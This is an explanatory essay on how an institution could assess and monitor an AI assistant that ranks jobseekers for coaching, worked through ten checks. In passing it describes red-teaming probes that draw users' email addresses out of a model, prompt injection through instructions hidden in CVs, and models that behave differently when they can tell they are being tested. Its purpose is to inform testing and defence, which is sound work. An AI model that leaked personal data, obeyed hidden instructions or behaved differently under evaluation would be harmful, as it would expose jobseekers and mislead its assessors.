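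The European Commission comes closest to having both the power to inspect models and a broad remit. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The law therefore allows the Commission to investigate how a chatbot affects its users, but its first reported inquiries are about hacking.

Part of the division between testing capabilities and measuring effects comes from the time and access each requires, not from institutions. A tester can measure hacking ability in a few weeks with only the model and a simulated network. Measuring what an algebra tutor does to exam results takes at least a school year and the cooperation of schools, so no agency could do it in a 30-day window before release. This is a good reason to measure effects after capabilities, but not to skip measuring them.

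Hiring is one of the easier cases to audit. Employers already have records of who applied and whom they interviewed, and the calculation is simple division. They often also know whom they interviewed before they bought the tool, which allows a before-and-after comparison that the impact ratio leaves out. A city that could demand those records, and employed a few people to analyse them, would learn within a year whether a tool had changed who gets an interview.

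## What an assessing institution would need to check

Public employment services keep records at least as good as an employer's. According to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), many already test or use algorithms to identify jobseekers who may need support. In its German data, about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the country's legal threshold for long-term unemployment. Other countries use different thresholds.

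An imaginary employment service can show what a thorough assessment would involve. The service registers 10,000 new jobseekers a year and has 1,000 places for intensive coaching. Without coaching, 1,500 of them (15%) would be out of work for more than a year. A supplier offers the service an assistant, built on a general-purpose language model, that reads each person's file, asks a few questions and ranks the jobseekers by priority, with the top 1,000 getting the coaching. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) studies jobseeker profiling in Germany under the same constraint, a fixed capacity to help. The constraint matters because moving one person up the list moves someone else down, and that person may never find out.

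The service, or an institution acting for it, would need to make ten checks. The last column shows whether the assessor can complete each check before release, can only forecast the result, or must wait until after release.

| Check | Question | Evidence, and who holds it | What counts as failure | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and people | What does the supplier claim, and whom does the system affect? | Contract and product documents (supplier); register of jobseekers (service) | No evidence could contradict the claim, or a group is missing from the records | Before |
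| 2. Validity | Does the test measure what the claim is about? | Test data and definitions (supplier); past cases (service) | The score could be good and the claim false | Before for past cases; forecast for future ones |
| 3. Elicitation and awareness | Did testers try as hard as a determined user would, and could the model tell? | Prompts, attempts and transcripts (assessor) | Harder or more realistic tests change the result | Before |
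| 4. Version | Did the assessor test the system that people will use? | Version records, instructions, tools, filters (supplier and model developer) | Any difference that nobody has tested | Before, and again after each change |
| 5. Uncertainty | How wrong could the result be? | Sample sizes and assumptions (assessor) | A single figure or grade, with no range | Before |
| 6. Scale and non-users | What happens when the whole service uses it, including to people it ranks low? | Trial results and caseload data (service) | No estimate for the people who move down the list | Forecast |
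| 7. Decision rule | What will the service do with each possible result? | A dated, signed rule (service) | No rule for "unknown", or a rule written after the results | Before |
| 8. Containment | Could the test hurt anyone? | Permissions and network settings (assessor) | A test can affect a person who has not agreed to it | Before testing |
| 9. Access and independence | Could the assessor see enough, and report it freely? | Contracts, funding, access records (assessor and supplier) | The supplier controls the questions or the publication | Before |
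| 10. Monitoring and withdrawal | Would anyone notice a mistake, and could they switch the system off? | Outcomes (service and employers); a tested fallback (service) | No outcome data, or no way to work without the system | Plan before; results after |

### Checks 1 and 2: the claim and the test

The supplier claims in its brochure that the assistant finds "the people who need help most". No test could contradict this, because nobody has defined need. After some questions, the supplier settles on a better claim, that 450 of the 1,000 people the assistant ranks highest would stay unemployed for more than a year without help. That is 45%, three times the rate among all jobseekers.

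Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that an institution set out each such claim in a "Validity Case", with its evidence, its assumptions and the uses they justify. They distinguish three kinds of validity, and the assistant could fail on any of them:

- Construct validity concerns what the output means. If the service's files record when people leave the register, not when they start a job, somebody who gives up looking counts as a success.
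- Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship claimed. Caseworkers helped some jobseekers in the past, which shortened their unemployment. The assistant may learn that people like them are at low risk, and move them down the list. Splitting the old files at random into training and test sets would not expose the error, because both sets contain it.
- External validity concerns whether the result carries over to new people and circumstances. An assistant that learned from the files of a boom may rank people badly in a slump.

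Even an accurate score does not explain why somebody is at risk. If 45 of 100 people with identical files stay unemployed for more than a year, they may have lacked motivation or childcare, and the files do not show which. Mukundan and colleagues state the problem formally. Let *o* be everything in the files, *z* the hidden reason, and *q*(*z* | *o*) any rule for assigning reasons to files. Then *p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*) fits the files perfectly for any choice of *q*, because summing over *z* gives *p*(*o*). More files of the same kind therefore cannot show which rule is right. The service may use the score as a forecast, but a caseworker has no evidence for treating it as a sign of laziness.

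A bigger gap separates the supplier's claim from the service's goal of reducing long-term unemployment. Mukundan and colleagues point out that accurate predictions don't show that allocating help by a model's scores improves outcomes. If the people at highest risk are mostly ill, coaching may do little for them, and following even a perfectly accurate list would send coaches to the people they can help least.

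The assessor also has to find out who is missing from the data. The agency Barcelona Activa searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and its staff then choose whom to put forward to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the records contained almost none. The audit could not establish whether the agency had failed to reach them, somebody had filtered them out, or their records had been lost from the dataset.

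An assessor who checks only the totals can miss gaps worth investigating. Women were 51.5% of the agency's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. These gaps do not prove discrimination, because the data did not include qualifications or experience.

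### Check 3: how hard the testers tried

The jobseekers' files contain health problems, debts and criminal records, and the assistant might reveal one person's details to another. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how an auditor can turn a risk like this into a grade. All three work for Eticas, which sells audits, so the paper is partly an advertisement for its method. But the chain of steps is clear enough for others to copy:

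1. Name the risk and the mechanism. Here the risk is a leak of personal data, and the mechanism is that a model repeats details somebody gave it earlier in the conversation.
2. Choose probes, which are procedures for provoking the mechanism. The first probe simply asks for an email address. The second begins with one example of a model giving an address away, and the third begins with three examples.
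3. Calculate a metric, in this case the share of attempts that produced the address. The results were 0%, 51% and 84%.
4. Convert each result into a severity from 0 to 5, using thresholds set beforehand. These three became 1, 4 and 5.
5. Take the worst severity as the grade, from A to E. The model got an E.

An auditor who stopped after the first probe would have reported no leaks. The average of the three results, 45%, would also mislead, because an attacker who knows the third method does not use the other two. Grading by the worst result makes sense for a flaw that people will look for. But it also makes the grade depend on the auditor's effort, since an extra probe can make the grade worse but never better. Two suppliers' grades are comparable only if both were tested with the same probes.

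The thresholds are judgements too. The highest severity starts at 60% for this mechanism, but at 30% when a model reproduces personal data from its training, because the user then has no idea that the system holds the data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first calibration and publish them for this example, but keep most of the others private, so neither a supplier with a bad grade on another risk nor the public could check the reasoning. The numbers come from published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, a very old model, not from an audit of a working product.

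No list of probes is complete, so any reassuring result depends on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify those assumptions, and have outside experts review the justifications. For any existing model, they want developers to justify three assumptions: that the testers considered every relevant way to cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full capability.

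The second assumption is easy to get wrong. An assistant that cannot state jobseekers' ethnicity when an assessor asks could still rank them by ethnicity, for example by marking down certain postcodes. Its inability to answer would rule this out only if naming somebody's ethnicity were a necessary step towards discriminating.

The assumption about full capability is more plausible for this assistant than for the most powerful models, because the testers only have to outdo the people who might misuse it. Those people are mostly jobseekers who hide instructions in a CV and employees who are curious about a neighbour. A few skilled testers working with the filters switched off should be able to outdo them. For a system that might pursue its own aims, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption.

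Invented jobseekers have tidy CVs that look like a test. To guard against evaluation awareness, the assessor can repeat the test with past jobseekers' files, with the names changed. If the assistant treats the two sets differently, the results from the invented set are unreliable.

### Checks 4 and 5: the version and the margin of error

The supplier tests the assistant in March. By September, the underlying model's developer has updated the model, the supplier has shortened the assistant's instructions to save money, and the service has asked for a tool that books appointments. The assessor should test the assistant with all these changes together, because changes that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

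The evidence for this check is split among several parties. The supplier knows its own instructions, only the model's developer knows what changed in the model, and the service decides which tools to connect. Barcelona Activa could not see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates, or the results of any fairness tests the vendor had run. The platform also let the agency's staff filter candidates by sex and age, and according to Galdón-Clavell nobody recorded when they did. A buyer can fix both problems by requiring notice of every change in the contract and by keeping a log as part of its own procedures.

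The supplier's 45% comes from the 100 people the assistant ranked highest in a set of old files. A sample that small has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Only 20 of the 100 were over 55, and the margin for that group is about 22 points, so an institution can learn hardly anything about older jobseekers from the test.

Those margins cover only sampling error. They don't account for the possibility that a closed file doesn't mean someone found a job, or that employers now hire differently. A letter grade can't convey the margins or these doubts. The assessor has to state the doubts in words and say which way each would shift the result.

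### Check 6: the people further down the list

To learn whether the assistant's ranking does any good, the service could assign its 1,000 coaching places by lottery in the first year. It would draw 500 people at random from the first thousand on the list and 500 from the second thousand. The service would coach as many people as before, and it could fairly compare those who were coached with those who weren't.

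Imagine these results:

| Group | Still unemployed after a year, without coaching | With coaching | Cases prevented if all 1,000 get coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousand (highest risk) | 45% | 41% | 40 |
| Second thousand | 25% | 15% | 100 |

The supplier's prediction was exactly right, yet the assistant's order appears worse than coaching the second thousand first. The evidence for this is uncertain. The effect in the first group is four points with a margin of error of six, so it could be zero. The two groups' effects differ by six points with a margin of error of eight, so that difference could also be zero.

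The lottery measures the effect on individuals, not the total effect on the region. Coached jobseekers may take vacancies that others on the register would have filled, and caseworkers may stop reading the files of anyone below the top 1,000. Randomising whole towns would measure more of these effects.

Some services will use simulation. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simulated employment service that uses a simple statistical model to sort invented jobseekers into low and high prospects. The simulation showed a trade-off between different long-term goals of fairness. The number of misclassified people in the disadvantaged group rose, and the model put some of them in the low-prospect class mainly because they belonged to that group. These results are useful for deciding what to look for, but they don't estimate the effects in a real town.

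Whatever method it uses, the institution would need to compare the assistant with the present system rather than with perfection. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites Swiss research from 2007 suggesting that statistical rules may do better than caseworkers at assigning unemployed people to programmes. An assessment that counts the assistant's errors but ignores the caseworkers' could lead the institution to keep a worse system.

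This is still a forecast. People count as long-term unemployed only after a year, so the lottery takes well over a year to produce a result, and the labour market will have changed by then.

### Check 7: a rule for every answer

By the time the results arrive, the service has paid the supplier and a minister has announced the project, so everyone involved has a reason to read them kindly. The service should therefore write its rule before the lottery begins. For instance:

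- If coaching clearly does more for the first thousand than for the second, the service adopts the assistant's order.
- If it clearly does less, the service does not use that order.
- If the difference is within the margin of error, the lottery runs for another year in the same offices, caseworkers can override the list, and a named official decides by a fixed date.

The imaginary result falls under the third rule. Coaching cut long-term unemployment by seven points, give or take four, across both groups, so the coaching works. But it is still unknown whether the assistant should decide who gets it. Without the third rule, a service under pressure would probably cite the seven-point drop and adopt the assistant.

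Barnett and Thiergart recommend a much stricter default for high-risk systems, under which development should stop unless outside reviewers find it very probable that the assumptions hold. This is defensible for systems that could cause a catastrophe, which are the ones they have in mind. It would be a mistake in the jobseekers' case, because somebody has to get the 1,000 places and nobody has justified the assumptions behind the caseworkers' list either.

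According to Mukundan and colleagues, when the evidence does not support a claim, an institution can narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider decisions it has already made. For example, the service might keep the assistant for summarising files and drop the ranking.

### Checks 8 and 9: the assessor's own conduct

An assistant that can book appointments can also cancel them, and a jobseeker who misses an appointment may lose a payment. The test copy should therefore have no connection to the real calendar or the benefits system, and its messages should go to addresses that nobody uses. Realistic files make a better test but do more harm if they leak, so the assessor should keep them on the service's own computers. Someone who can stop the test needs to watch it.

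The evidence for this check belongs to the assessor, who may also be the one who was careless, so a second organisation should review the settings. The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why. In October, AISI published a follow-up investigation into Mythos 5's part in the incident.

An assessor can have good access without full independence, or the reverse. The Barcelona auditors had excellent access to the agency's operating data, covering five years, but not to the vendor's matching method. They published unflattering results, but their funding terms limited them to bias and fairness. They flagged privacy and governance as risks but did not measure them.

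Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives. The employment service could hire a commercial auditor, give a university team the same data, and let an organisation of unemployed people choose some of the questions. The right mix depends on the risk. AISI argues that state bodies are uniquely able to bring national security information into a test. That information is valuable for testing a model that can hack, but of little use for testing a list of jobseekers.

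### Check 10: watching the system in use

The assessor can confirm before release that a monitoring plan exists and that the off switch works, but can check what the monitoring finds only after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) surveys the state of the art for the US government's AI testing centre. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and it divides monitoring into six categories.

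| Category | What it covers | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the people it puts first still at the highest risk? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Does every office get its list on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do caseworkers still read the files? |
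| Security | Attacks and misuse | Do hidden instructions in a CV move anyone up? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Do staff follow the rules on who may see a file? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Has long-term unemployment in the region fallen? |

Rao and colleagues found serious gaps in monitoring. Monitors have no trusted standards for their methods and often no baseline to compare results with. The correct answers tend to arrive late or never. Organisations share little about what goes wrong, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. There is no agreement on who should monitor, how often, or what should trigger a new test. Workshop participants raised the widest range of problems about human factors, which Rao and colleagues think may be because researchers have neglected them.

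The row on large-scale impacts matters most to the region but has the least guidance available. Rao and colleagues limit their report to the AI system and the components it interacts with directly, leaving out social indicators and broader economic trends, so the service would have to borrow its methods from labour economists.

In Barcelona, employers did not systematically report what became of shortlisted candidates, so the agency could not learn whether its shortlists were any good. It could still have tracked whom it shortlisted. The gap between the rates at which it shortlisted men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in only one of those years would have misrepresented the other. Galdón-Clavell cautions that the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3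 points, so women's chances also improved relative to men's, though the data do not show why.

### How results would expose a bad assessment

Monitoring can show whether an assessment was right only if the assessor wrote down forecasts that could turn out wrong. Even then, a successful service can make a correct forecast look wrong. For example, an assessor might forecast that 45% of the first thousand people would stay unemployed without coaching. The service coaches all of them, and 35% stay unemployed. Either coaching worked better than expected, or these people were never at such high risk.

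The service can test which explanation is right by continuing to allocate 100 of the places by lot among 200 people from the first thousand. If about 45% of the 100 people without coaching stay unemployed, the forecast was right and the coaching helped. If only about 35% do, the assistant overstated the risk and the coaching made little difference. With 100 people a year, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a clear answer may take two or three years.

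The pattern of errors would also indicate which check failed. If the forecast holds in the cities and fails in rural offices, the old files did not represent the new users. A sudden drop in accuracy after an update suggests that nobody tested the new version properly. If staff extract personal data with a request that no tester tried, the elicitation was too weak. If the assessor's 95% ranges were well calibrated, about one result in twenty should fall outside them. If a third do, the assessor was overconfident, and the service should widen the ranges in that assessor's next report.

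The service can switch the assistant off only if caseworkers can still rank jobseekers without it. To make sure they can, each office could work from its own list for a day every few months. The service also needs to review the people whom a faulty version ranked too low, because turning off the software does not give them the coaching they missed.

### Planned changes and expiring tests

Requiring a full assessment of every update would slow the supplier's fixes, but requiring none would leave the original assessment out of date within months. The US Food and Drug Administration has a compromise for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that a manufacturer can submit, covering the changes it intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and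 risks. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The acceptance criteria matter most in the plan because the manufacturer sets them before it knows how the new version performs. Under the previous version of the guidance, FDA (2024), test data should also be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. Departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of the law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

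Gasser and colleagues praise the guidance as an example of oversight that revises itself, but they describe it as a requirement on deployers. The guidance makes non-binding recommendations to manufacturers, although an authorised plan has legal force.

The supplier of the jobseeker assistant could promise to retrain it every January on the latest files, to test it on offices whose files it was not trained on, and to release the new version only if at least 40% of the people it ranks highest turn out to have been long-term unemployed. If the supplier wanted the assistant to recommend benefit cuts as well, the assistant would need a new assessment.

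A change control plan covers changes to the system, but a test can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because suppliers learn to pass it or the labour market changes. Gasser and colleagues therefore want every major evaluation framework to include a sunset clause that invalidates a benchmark unless someone periodically shows that it still measures what it should. The service might let its ranking test expire after two years unless the scores still match what happened to the jobseekers.

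Renewal may become a formality, particularly if the only alternative is to have no test. A sunset clause should therefore specify what happens once the test expires. The clause has little force if the assistant carries on as before, but the supplier has a strong reason to help with renewal if the service goes back to the caseworkers' list until the test is renewed.

### Before release or after it?

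Critics of assessment before release think much of this effort comes at the wrong time. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Omaar, in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, supported the veto because the bill relied on assessments made before deployment, which cannot fully anticipate harm that depends on how people use a model. Omaar would rather have safety institutes track real incidents and use them to choose what to test. The article gives the example of face recognition, where NIST tests products already on the market. During the pandemic, NIST found that some algorithms that worked well on bare faces did badly on masked ones, a problem nobody had much reason to test for in 2018.

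Incident reports are a good way to find surprises, but a jobseeker who drops from place 950 to place 1,050 doesn't know it and so can't report it. Rao and colleagues cite the same worry, that incident reports may miss harm that is spread over thousands of people and invisible in any one case. Finding such harm requires a comparison group, which is easiest to set up before everybody has the system.

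Trials before adoption can also catch effects that no benchmark would. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics pupils. Those with access to a general-purpose GPT-4 chatbot did better in practice sessions, but worse than the control group once they had to work without it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the harm. A school authority that ran this trial before buying an algebra tutor would learn which version to buy without putting a whole year group's exam results at risk.

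The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that assessment before release comes too late. Like METR, it raises the risk of theft before release, and it notes that Meta's LLaMA leaked. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build. The danger is real, but defining those systems requires forecasts about models that nobody has trained, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that several assumptions behind such forecasts cannot currently be justified. A government could still forbid some projects on weak evidence if the possible harm were great enough. The jobseeker assistant poses no such threat while it sits on the supplier's computers, so a check before release is early enough for this system.

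### Does the harm come from the model or from its use?

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm comes from whole systems of people, rules and technology, and that testing one component may not reduce it. The essay draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, when a levee broke and the authorities later built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee does not fix either of those problems.

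An assessing institution would need to check how a system performs in use, as well as how the model performs alone. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people in which language models did well on medical scenarios when tested alone, but people who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. An audit in Barcelona could not determine whether the disparities came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the staff.

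These findings are a reason to test the system in its setting, as checks 1, 6 and 10 require, but models still need testing too. If a model gives out personal data in 84% of attempts, every organisation that builds on it inherits the problem, and it takes far less work for the developer to find it once than for a hundred employment services to find it separately. The Knight essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses, with help from outside experts. This division of work is sensible provided that deployers can get the information they need from developers, but Barcelona Activa was unable to get that information.

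### Political choices

No test can settle whether the service should coach the people at highest risk or the people whom coaching helps most. Based on the lottery's results, coaching the first group prevents about 40 cases of long-term unemployment, and coaching the second prevents about 100. Someone could still prefer to coach the first group, because they are worse off and a decent society might help them even when it is harder. Berman and Cooper would leave this kind of question to governance.

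If officials don't discuss the choice, the supplier makes it for them by training the assistant to predict risk, and it then looks like a technical detail. An assessment can make the choice explicit and estimate its downside, in this case about 60 more people out of work for over a year, though the margin of error is wide. Elected representatives can then decide whether the benefits justify it. They should do so before the service writes the decision rule, because the rule depends on what they want the coaching to achieve.

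### The cost to small developers

Much of the cost of the ten checks is the same for a small supplier as for a large one. If an assessment costs €200,000, it takes a fifth of the revenue of a supplier with one €1 million contract, but 0.4% of the revenue of a supplier with fifty such contracts. Small suppliers might leave the market, and employment services would then depend on a few large companies, which could more easily refuse them information.

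Sharing the cost of assessment is better than exempting small suppliers, because a jobseeker loses as much from a small company's mistake as from a large one's. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends shared infrastructure for at least some of the work, partly because many deployers are small businesses or public bodies. Twenty employment services using the same assistant could each pay €10,000 towards a single assessment, then check only what differs in their own regions. A public body could maintain the test files and the probes for leaks of personal data, so that no supplier has to invent them.

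Much of the work belongs to the service rather than the supplier, because the service has the register, runs the lottery, writes the decision rule and learns who found a job. It should pay for those checks itself and add their cost to the assistant's price when comparing it with hiring more coaches.
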